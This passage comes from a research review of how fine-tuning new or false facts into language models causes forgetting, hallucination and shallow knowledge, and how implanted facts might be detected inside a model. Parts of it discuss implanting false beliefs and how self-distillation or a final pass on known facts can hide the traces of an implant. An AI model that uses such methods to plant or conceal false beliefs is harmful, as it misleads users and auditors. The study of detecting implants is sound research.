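As an example with invented numbers, suppose Italy leads Greece by a margin of 3 and the model learns 10,000 new facts. Each shifts the gap by a random amount whose standard deviation is 0.04 times the overlap. Because random shifts add up with the square root of their number, the total has a standard deviation of 0.04 × 100 × the overlap:

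| Overlap | Standard deviation of the total shift | Chance that Greece overtakes Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | about 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | practically zero |

With a margin of 1.5 instead of 3, the chance at an overlap of 0.7 would be about 30%. This fits the finding that models lose more of the facts they store less strongly.

The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed and that each new fact has a different answer. Neither assumption held in the experiments, since the drift measurements show that the keys moved, and the same countries recurred many times as answers.

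If the measured similarities are used as the overlaps, the theory sometimes fails to predict even which condition causes more forgetting. A million random identifiers would give an $S$ of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places would give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of 0 to 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The hidden states of all names may share a large component that plays no part in recall, in which case the relevant overlap for random identifiers would be far below 0.45. The theory gives a plausible reason why names matter, but it can't yet predict the size of their effect.

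### Preventing the damage

The most effective remedy that Kaplan and colleagues found is self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then trained it on known and unknown facts together. During this second stage, they penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the saved copy. They compared this with other methods at their best settings:

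| Method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| penalty on changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| low-rank updates (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| training attention blocks only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In the experiment with name-like places, it also kept drift near 5%. A penalty on weight changes works less well. According to the associative-memory account, this is because the penalty limits the size of each update regardless of which old facts overlap with the new one, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the answer scores that interference disturbs. Constraining only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as constraining all of them, but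 constraining 76 random tokens did not help.

Self-distillation penalizes any change in the model's outputs, whatever the cause, so its success is not evidence that interference, rather than an answering habit, explains the errors.

Training only the attention blocks stores almost no new facts, so it suits developers who want to teach just a format or style. According to an appendix to the same study, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, which conflicts with the 93.1% above. On the Alpaca data, the loss was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

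### Which questions suffer most

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the damage spreads between kinds of fact and kinds of task. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major subject. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of these people through further training on biographies, and then fine-tuned it on questions. The baseline model saw only questions about people it knew. In each of four other versions, the questions about one attribute were about unknown people instead. The test used known people who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions:

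| Attribute taught with unknown people | Baseline accuracy on that attribute | Accuracy after training on unknown people |
|---|---|---|
| birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| university | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three points. On real-world questions, it fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Larger models also lost accuracy on the affected attribute, with Qwen 2.5 32B losing about 74% of its baseline accuracy.

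These figures compare two fine-tuned models, rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, so they do not strictly measure forgetting. The baseline was trained to answer birth-year questions about known people, and the other model was not. Part of the gap may therefore come from a lack of training in recalling that attribute. Consistent with this, the damage grew slowly as the share of unknown people rose, as long as some questions about the attribute still concerned known people. When Dang and colleagues removed those questions, training on even a small number of unknown people caused severe damage.

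The most affected facts had also been added to the model recently, so this is mainly evidence that learning new facts can impair knowledge of facts learned slightly earlier. Only the real-world questions test knowledge from the original pretraining.

The researchers also trained models on reasoning tasks, such as working out whether a person's birth year is odd. When one task used unknown people, accuracy on that task fell by 25.6% on average. They then tested reworded versions:

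| Test question compared with the training task | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| similar words, same meaning | 18.8% |
| similar words, different meaning | 16.6% |
| different words, same meaning | 6.7% |
| different words, different meaning | 5.9% |

For instance, a question about whether the birth year is even shares almost all its words with the original question but has the opposite answer. The damage correlated much more strongly with similarity in wording than with similarity in meaning. It was also greater on plain questions about the facts than on other reasoning tasks, which shared fewer words with the training task.

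### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues measured attention from the middle and later layers to a person's name just before the model produced the fact. Training on unknown people reduced this attention, and accuracy fell with it. Adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention blocks close to their original values reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further even as accuracy improved, so weaker attention can't be the whole explanation.

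Zucchet and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their models, attention patterns stayed stable while old facts disappeared, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse. They attribute the loss to the feed-forward blocks. Kaplan and colleagues' results support this, since training only the feed-forward blocks caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. Attention may still play a role, because changes in the feed-forward blocks alter the hidden states from which later layers compute attention. The training data also differed. Training on short questions about strangers is more likely to make a model neglect the name than training on full biographies.

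Some of the lost facts are probably still in the weights. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown people, then on a small set of known people. When the known people made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to the baseline and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples into the rest. Accuracy recovered considerably even for attributes that the final examples did not cover, so the model can't simply have relearned the facts in those examples.

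A model that gets an old fact wrong after fine-tuning may still know it. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy on general trivia fell from 65% to 44%. In 77% of the 300 newly wrong answers they examined, the problem was the answer's format or length, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of these cases. Format is a less likely cause in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, where the training and test questions looked the same, but they also allow that interference may block recall without erasing the fact.

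### The case for an answering habit

There is good evidence that models learn to answer questions they should decline. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model trained on questions it can't answer learns to guess blindly, based on the answers such questions usually have. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to splitting its prediction evenly between B and C.

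A model fine-tuned on trivia questions, with the unfamiliar ones relabelled "I don't know", gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were put on randomly chosen questions instead, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity. The first model had therefore learned when to give the reply, and not just how often.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found the habit in longer answers. They trained Qwen 3 4B on 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, changing only whether the factual claims in the answers were ones the base model could recall. They then asked for biographies of 500 people:

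| Share of known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Claims in the biographies that the evidence supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Refusals almost disappeared even though the training data always contained the same number of them. The answers with unknown claims also contained fewer claims on average, a difference the researchers could not control. That difference is unlikely to explain such a large change.

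A model may have an internal mechanism that controls whether it answers or refuses, and training on new facts could alter it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified directions in the hidden states of Gemma 2 models that separate familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question, and strengthening the "familiar" direction could make it invent an answer.

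All of this mainly explains why a model stops responding "I don't know." The model was already naming a country for Milan, so this does not explain why it stops naming the right one.

A narrower habit might explain both the effect of names and the weaker attention that Dang and colleagues measured. A model trained on thousands of place names it can't look up could learn to rely less on the name and more on a guess. This habit would carry over to real places, but should do so less after training on names like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The main evidence against this explanation is that the models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments eventually learned every new fact. By the end of training, looking up the name gave the right answer for the new places too, yet the errors about old places remained.

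Distinguishing interference from guessing requires looking at which wrong answers the model gives, not just its accuracy. If new facts interfere with old ones, the model should place Milan in the countries of the new places whose names most resemble it. If the model is guessing, its errors should spread almost evenly across countries, because the researchers balanced the countries in the training data.

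Models also become worse at judging whether they can answer a question, which a simple answering habit does not predict. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia facts, and its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. They also asked the model whether it could answer each question. Before training, it gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't about 69% of the time. After training, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance. In a comparison of seven models, some became overconfident, as the habit would predict, but others denied that they could answer questions they would have got right.

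Interference better explains errors about facts the model knew before fine-tuning, while the habit of answering better explains invented answers to questions it could never answer. A single fine-tuning run can cause both kinds of error.

### Damage as evidence of late learning

This damage appears in facts other than the implanted one, unlike a failed reversal or two-hop question. A model can say that Bergadena is in Greece, as it was trained to, and still make new mistakes about Milan, so an investigator who asks only about Bergadena will miss the damage.

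Where the new errors cluster could narrow the search for the implanted fact, though they can't identify it. If the results above apply here, the errors should cluster around entities with names like the new ones and around questions worded like the training examples. Many new errors about Mediterranean towns would suggest that someone had taught the model about places. Implanted facts sometimes also appear in answers to unrelated questions, which would be a more direct clue.

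The absence of damage to old facts is only weak evidence that no one implanted a new one. Training on random identifiers causes almost no damage, self-distillation removes most of it, and training on a few known facts at the end can hide much of what remains. Kaplan and colleagues taught their models at least a thousand new facts at a time, whereas a single implanted fact might disturb too few neighbouring facts for anyone to notice.

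Implanting one fact through tens of thousands of documents takes many weight updates, and more updates can do more harm to what the model already knew. Dang and colleagues found this when they taught a model unknown birth years by continued pretraining on questions. With 16 examples per update, its accuracy on known birth years was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained only on known people. With one example per update, and so far more updates on the same data, its accuracy was 1.9%, compared with 41.9% for the model trained only on known people.

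## Whether timing or training text causes the differences

Most comparisons are between fine-tuned facts that appeared in a few similar texts and pretrained facts that appeared in many different ones. If the fine-tuned facts fail a test, there are two rival explanations. The timing claim is that after pretraining, a model stores new facts in a less usable way, whatever text it learns them from. The text claim is that fine-tuned facts fail because their texts are few, uniform and poorly connected to other material, and that the same texts would have caused the same failures at any point in pretraining.

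### An experiment with four groups of facts

To separate the effects of timing and training text, a researcher could invent 400 facts and split them at random into four groups. Two groups appear early in training and two appear late. In each pair, one group appears in sparse text, such as a single repeated sentence. The other appears in varied text, with paraphrases, both orders of the entities, and documents that explain the fact's consequences. Every fact gets the same number of exposures, and the researcher tests the model on all four groups in the same way.

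These invented results show the percentage of facts that a model can use in two-hop questions:

| What is true | Early, sparse | Early, varied | Late, sparse | Late, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only timing matters | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| only text matters | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| each matters separately | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| varied text helps, but only early | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The usual comparison is between early facts with varied text and late facts with sparse text. It gives 60% against 20% in every row, so it can't distinguish the claims. With all four groups, the researcher can calculate the effects of timing and text separately. Write $E$ and $L$ for early and late, and $s$ and $v$ for sparse and varied:

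$$\text{timing} = \frac{E_s + E_v}{2} - \frac{L_s + L_v}{2}, \qquad \text{text} = \frac{E_v + L_v}{2} - \frac{E_s + L_s}{2}$$

The timing effect is 40 points in the first row and 0 in the second, while the text effect is 0 in the first and 40 in the second. Both effects are 20 points in each of the last two rows, which differ only in the interaction, $(E_v - E_s) - (L_v - L_s)$. The interaction is 0 when timing and text act separately and 40 when varied text helps only early facts. The last column matters most to anyone who implants facts, because it shows whether better documents would solve the problem.

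Forgetting makes it hard to vary timing alone. If the researcher tests every group at the end of training, the model has had longer to forget the early facts. Testing each group a fixed number of steps after its last exposure removes that difference, but it tests the early facts on a less capable model, which may fail two-hop questions for that reason alone. Alternatively, the researcher could repeat the early facts until the end of training and show the late facts only in the final stretch. The last exposure to both groups would then come at the same time, but the exposures would be spaced differently. Since the last two designs both have flaws, a result that held in both would be the most convincing.

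The experiment is feasible because the inserted texts would take up little of the pretraining data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted four invented texts into the pretraining data of a one-billion-parameter model, often enough for the model to learn them, and changed only 0.012% of the data. At that rate, 400 texts would take up about 1.2%. No study seems to have run all four groups and then tested for direction and combination, but several come close.

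### The same facts at different points in pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, varied both timing and text. They took versions of the open model OLMo saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. They then resumed pretraining with the original data and settings, but added invented passages, such as one about the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

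The rise in a key phrase's log-probability from each exposure did not differ significantly between the three points in training, so a model trained on nearly nine times as much text learned about as much each time. The rise was larger in the model with seven billion parameters than in the one with one billion.

Between exposures, the model lost part of the gain. The share it retained, $R$, fell with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure:

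$$\Delta R \approx -a \log\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore costs as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. Chang and colleagues estimated it for test sentences that paraphrased a statement in the passage and for ones that combined several statements:

| Test sentence | Training text | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
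|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase | repeated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| paraphrase | varied | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| combination | repeated | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| combination | varied | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

With repeated text, forgetting was slowest at the last point because the learning rate had fallen by then. The advantage disappeared when all three versions trained at the same constant rate. Varied text slowed forgetting at the first two points but not at the last. This faintly resembles the bottom row of the invented table, but the differences are small and the change in learning rate may have contributed to them.

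These results count against a strong timing claim, at least for how models store knowledge. They don't settle whether timing affects how models use that knowledge, because Chang and colleagues did not test reversed recall, and their combination sentences drew on statements from a single passage.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, using a modified version of the same invented passages. They took OLMo checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained them further on biomedical abstracts and the invented passages, with each passage appearing ten times. Later checkpoints learned less about the passages, and their scores on six general tests fell more. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining ended up with the best scores on both the passages and the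 general tests.

They explain this by how widely a model spreads its use of memory. A feed-forward block can be described as a list of memory vectors, which it adds together in proportions that depend on the input. Let $\bar{c}_i$ be the average weight on vector $i$ across many tokens. The knowledge entropy of a layer is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\bar{c}_i}{\sum_k \bar{c}_k}$$

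If a layer uses all its vectors equally, $H$ is as high as possible, and if it uses only one, $H$ is zero. Knowledge entropy, the sum of $H$ over the layers, fell steadily during pretraining. Kim and colleagues suggest that new facts then overwrite the same few active vectors. Knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting, but any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining will correlate. Their intervention is better evidence. When they boosted the least active half of the vectors in the final model, it learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than a model from halfway through pretraining with similar entropy.

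The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured the immediate gain from an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured the relative improvement by the end of training, after the model had forgotten some of what it gained. The way training resumed may also matter, although Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with other batch sizes, learning rates and training text. Even if Kim and colleagues are right, they have shown only that models learn less from the same text late in training, not that they store what they learn in a different form.

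*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gives weak support to their result. The study trained six open models further on newer web text and tested them on events from after their original training data ended. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens per parameter tended to gain less (rank correlation −0.63), but with only six models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance.

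Testing every fact at the end of training gives facts that appeared late an advantage in recall. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the same biographies, book passages and test questions in different halves or quarters of training. By the end of training, the model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it had memorised texts from the last quarter better than a model trained on them throughout the run. Researchers usually test fine-tuned facts immediately after training, so the same advantage should make those facts look stronger than they are.

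The *Hubble* models are public, including versions saved during training. Someone could test the first-quarter model at the end of its first quarter and the last-quarter model at the end of training on reversed facts, so that the time since the last exposure is the same for both. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies, spread throughout pretraining. After many exposures, the larger of these models was better at recalling details from a person's name alone than a model trained on exact copies. But they did not vary when the paraphrases appeared in training.

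### When the model gets practice with questions

In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, the models always learned the facts in pretraining, and only the timing of the practice questions varied. One model was pretrained on a single version of each biography, then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people. It answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A model that saw the same biographies and the practice questions together in pretraining answered 86.6% correctly.

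The timing of the practice therefore made a difference of 77 points when the text was sparse. It made little difference when the text was varied, and the order of sentences mattered as well as the wording:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy with questions only after pretraining |
|---|---|
| one wording, one order | 9.7% |
| five wordings, one order | 41% |
| one wording, five orders | 70% |
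| five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before the text named it. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the earlier sentences about birthday and university, which are absent when a question gives only a name. After training on varied biographies, a probe could read all six attributes before the text stated any of them. Training on single biographies still failed with larger models, 1,350 passes over the data or different kinds of fine-tuning.

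Another of their results counts against a strict version of the text claim. They added 100,000 "celebrities", each with several varied biographies, to the pretraining data. Accuracy on the other people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies were unchanged. A model can therefore be accurate on a fact it saw only in sparse text if it has learned similar facts from varied text. Adding ordinary encyclopedia and book text instead did not help.

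This may resolve a conflict that *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points out between Allen-Zhu and Li's work and that of Chang and colleagues, who found only a modest benefit from paraphrasing. OLMo had already been trained on varied text about a great many people and places, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained from scratch. If so, facts introduced late in training should have an advantage, because the model has already learned how to store facts of their kind.

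### Better text for late facts

If training text causes the differences, changing only the text should make facts learned in fine-tuning behave more like pretrained ones. Zhao and colleagues first demonstrated a typical failure by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. After 40 passes, it correctly answered 11% of exam-style questions, such as one about the heat index recorded in a Philippine town. The same method taught it a tone of voice almost perfectly.

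They then trained nearly 700 models to find out what caused the gap, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact. Models learned facts better from question-answer pairs than from articles. The type of entity made little difference, even when the facts described a character the model was to play. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, though wrong numerical answers usually had the right order of magnitude. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though training grew in proportion. The failure with Wikipedia therefore came largely from teaching many numerical facts through articles and testing them with questions.

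Multi-step reasoning remained weak, even in models trained on worked examples of reasoning with the new facts. Yet the researchers had kept only questions that a model could answer five times out of five with the information in its prompt. The models learned all the new facts late, so the study can't show whether they would have done better had they learned them early. Zhao and colleagues also limit their conclusions to small training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

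Part of the difference between formats may come from which words the model has to predict. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats implanted facts as effectively as documents, but only when they trained the model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages. The best format also depends on the goal. In a small test, *Autolearn* (2026) found that question-answer pairs taught new facts better, while raw text did less damage to the model's knowledge of old ones.

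Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt (in-context learning). They then had a model write additional training text by rephrasing and reversing individual sentences, and by reading the whole set of documents and writing out inferences that connected one document to the others.

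When the documents about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities were in its prompt, the model chose the right name from four options almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning, it almost never did, although random guessing would score 25%. It did worse than chance because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. After fine-tuning with the additional text, it did about as well as with the documents in its prompt.

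The same study also tested models on an invented world of 110 categories with nonsense names, modelled on real animals and objects. Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because models could infer the answers from related facts. For example, a model that learns that eagles have wings can associate them with birds without having read that eagles are birds. Adding inferences to the training text improved the results further, often beyond those of in-context learning. The hardest questions were about categories whose parent category was the only fact given in the documents. In-context learning barely helped with these, so their difficulty can't come only from learning the facts late.

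The closed gap is strong evidence that training text causes the differences, but it is not evidence that the model learned to reverse facts by itself. Facts learned late passed the test because another model had already worked out the reversals and written them into the additional text, so many of the test questions no longer required a reversal.

Richer text helps in more realistic settings too. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) taught three open models 542 facts through long synthetic news articles that included consequences and opinions. This method did best on multi-hop questions and questions about causes, but it also trained the models to prefer some answers over others, so the text may not explain all of the improvement. Models trained on varied text can still fail to recall many facts. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* cites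 a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled only 62.7% of facts from further pretraining on encyclopedia-style documents, despite elaborate rewriting of the text.

### What else changes in fine-tuning

Besides timing and the wording of the facts, other differences between fine-tuning and pretraining include batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each update. Fine-tuning often uses small batches. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 to 128, the model gained more from each exposure but forgot much faster, especially on sentences that combined several statements. Small batches could therefore make facts introduced in fine-tuning look fragile even if the model would have stored them well under pretraining conditions.

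Developers also often use low-rank updates, which freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. Zhao and colleagues used this method throughout, so it may have caused some of the weaknesses they found. It can't be the main cause of every failure, since models trained on only one biography per person also failed when Allen-Zhu and Li updated all the weights.

The missing pretraining text may matter more. During pretraining, a new fact arrives among millions of unrelated texts, which help to preserve what the model already knows. But in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, mixing in old biographies only partly made up for the loss of old facts. The loss grew with the number of new people, and did not occur when the researchers fine-tuned on people from the pretraining data. Unrelated text can also weaken the new fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in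 Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding such text reduced a model's internal bias towards an implanted fact, but also affected how far the model treated the fact as true.

The best evidence that timing itself matters concerns skills. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained models on the same abstract exercises before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. Doing the exercises first improved later question answering the most. Doing them during pretraining helped less, and doing them afterwards gave no improvement on average, even with the best learning rate tested. On a separate test of four-step reasoning, a model that did the exercises after pretraining performed worse than one that never did them.

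In a 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu similarly reports that fine-tuning can't add missing skills in retrieval and multi-step reasoning unless it lasts about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of both from early in pretraining, while the model is still acquiring most of its knowledge. This supports a narrower claim about timing, that a model may be able to store a new fact at any time but has to develop the procedures for using facts early. It could then apply existing procedures to a fact learned late, as models did with John Doe's city in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, but fine-tuning would rarely create new procedures.

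### Which claim fits each signature

The evidence strongly favours training text over timing as the explanation for why models fail to reverse facts. Models also fail to reverse pretrained facts when the text gives them in only one order, and they can reverse facts learned late when the text includes the reversal. Late training can even teach a model how relations reverse. Zhu and colleagues further trained a pretrained GPT-2 model on their text about made-up families. Its accuracy in inverting relations stated in the prompt rose from 6% to 99%, with a sudden jump once it had seen enough examples, as in models trained from scratch. For facts stored in the weights, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) had a small Qwen model memorise facts and then showed it how to reverse some of them. The model then answered 26% of reversed questions about the others, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

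The evidence on combining facts also favours training text over timing as the cause, but less clearly. Models also fail to combine pretrained facts that the pretraining text never combines, and *Rote Learning Considered Useful* found that examples of use improved two-hop answers about facts learned late. But Zhao and colleagues found weak reasoning that persisted after practice, and the evidence on skills suggests that models learn to use their knowledge more easily early in training. Both causes probably contribute, and varied text may help more when it comes early. Only the full experiment could measure how much each cause matters.

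**Speed.** Neither claim has good support. Chang and colleagues found no change in learning per exposure, Kim and colleagues found that late models learn less, and Zucchet and colleagues found that small models learned about new people more easily as training went on. A fact's familiarity matters more than any of these differences, as the study of medical terms showed. Earlier training text also affects how fast a model learns later. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), small models trained on each person's records in chronological order needed 24% to 48% fewer steps to insert or update a fact than models trained on shuffled records. Slow learning may therefore reflect how a developer organised the pretraining data.

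**Errors about old facts.** The way new facts are written strongly affects how much a model forgets old ones. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, models kept far more of an old fact when later facts came as varied examples than when they came as repeated statements. Kaplan and colleagues found that the names in the new facts also matter. But variety doesn't fully explain the differences, because Zucchet and colleagues used varied text and still saw old knowledge collapse. Timing may also contribute, since Kim and colleagues' later models forgot more, although their tests measured general ability and not particular facts. Models also forget during pretraining. The *Hubble* models forgot the texts from the first quarter of pretraining before it ended.

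## What shallow knowledge should look like inside a model

An implanted fact could fail behavioural tests because of its training text and still sit in the model in the same form as a natural fact. To check this, researchers have to look at the model's hidden states, and they need to know beforehand what shallow knowledge would look like there. The word "shallow" is too vague to tell them, because people use it for at least five properties:

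1. Tied to particular wording: the model gives the fact only when the prompt resembles the training text.
2. Reachable by one route: the model can recall the fact from one starting point, or for one purpose, but not for others.
3. Laid over an older fact: the model gives the new answer, but the old one survives in its weights.
4. Represented as untrue: the model repeats the claim, but its hidden states resemble those for false or hypothetical statements.
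5. Easily abandoned: the model drops the claim when someone challenges it.

### One false fact with five possible defects

Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Imagine five models trained on this claim, all of which answer "450°F" to a direct question. Each could have one of the defects without the others:

| Defect | What the model does | Why the other defects need not follow |
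|---|---|---|
| tied to wording | completes full sentences, but not "Cake temperature:" | in familiar wording, it can recall the fact from either end and defend it |
| reachable by one route | cannot say what bakes at 450°F | it can answer questions that start from cakes in any wording |
| laid over an older fact | still holds 350°F in its weights | it can know the old figure and reject it |
| represented as untrue | has hidden states for the claim that resemble those for fiction | it can use and defend the claim as consistently as an actor stays in character |
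| easily abandoned | agrees with any user who objects | it may give up true facts just as readily |

Experiments have produced several of these defects. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on invented countries and capitals. They first trained one copy on other capitals in five formats, including questions and commands, and the second copy on those capitals only in full sentences. Both copies then learned the same new capitals from the same sentences, and both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was the list entry "- Capital of X:", which was new to both, the first copy was right 97.7% of the time and the second 0% of the time. Yet the second copy had learned the capitals just as firmly, since the two did not differ detectably in their margins, the lead of the right answer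 over the best wrong one.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied when models revert to old facts after being taught new ones. In their example, a Llama 3 model that had learned the name of a new US president answered "Joe Biden" again if the prompt first asked whether Biden was president. When the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the model gave that answer in 49% of cases after plain fine-tuning and 73% after AlphaEdit, a method that edits selected weights. The rates for edits in general are probably lower, because the researchers built the test from cases that met their definition of a superficial edit. A reminder of a wrong answer might also mislead a model about a fact it learned in pretraining, so the test should be run on those facts too, for comparison.

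Old knowledge may survive most fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an invented grammar, then trained them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The time to suppress the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose them was inversely proportional to its square. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. These experiments didn't involve single facts, but they suggest that an old answer can remain in the weights even when the new one is firmly established.

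A model may also retain the original fact and still hold to the new one. In one transcript from Slocum and colleagues, a Qwen 3 model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. By contrast, their model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### From a failure to a property inside the model

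The argument for detecting shallowness from the inside has four premises and a conclusion, and there is a serious objection to each:

1. *Facts learned late show a failure.* Many do not, because better training text prevents it. A failed prompt can also mislead, as it would have done with the invented capitals.
2. *Pretrained facts with the same exposure do not show it.* This is the weakest premise. Pretrained facts also fail when the text gives them in only one wording, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, or never combines them, as Karmim and colleagues found.
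3. *A particular internal property causes the failure.* Researchers often test this by changing a hidden state to see whether the right answer returns. But a change that repairs a failure need not undo its cause, just as glasses correct blurred vision without changing the eye. The same failure can also have different causes. Zhang and colleagues traced failed two-hop questions to upper layers that had never learned to use the bridge entity, while Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traced them to the hidden state of the bridge entity itself.
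4. *Shallow implants have that property.* This may be true for one meaning of "shallow" and false for the other four. Much of the evidence also comes from facts taught through a few sentences, and a fact taught through tens of thousands of varied documents may be different.
5. *Measuring the property therefore reveals shallowness.* This does not follow, even if all the premises are true. If every shallow fact has the property, then a fact without it is not shallow. But a fact with the property could still be deep, unless deep facts lack it.

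As with the behavioural tests, each prediction therefore needs a comparable natural fact.

### Reading and replacing hidden states

The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is the logit lens. A model converts its last hidden state into probabilities for the next token using a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden state $h^{\ell}$ of an earlier layer:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell})\right)$$

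The final LayerNorm rescales the model's activations before the prediction step. Applying both to an intermediate layer's output gives roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the logit lens on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They measured how readable the bridge entity, "Stevie Wonder", was at the end of the song's title, then changed the song to "Thriller" and measured it again. In Llama 2 7B, the right song made the bridge entity more readable in up to 71% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They then artificially made the bridge entity more readable. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gave when the prompt named Stevie Wonder. Larger models did better on the first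 step but not on the second.

The logit lens can miss an entity that the model has identified but is not about to output. Patchscopes instead uses the model to describe a hidden state. The researcher writes a prompt that lists several entities with short descriptions, ending in a placeholder "x", and replaces the hidden state of "x" with the one under study. If the model continues with "Stevie Wonder, an American singer", the hidden state contained that entity.

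Both methods show only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers turn to activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the hidden state at one layer and token with the saved one.
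3. Check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

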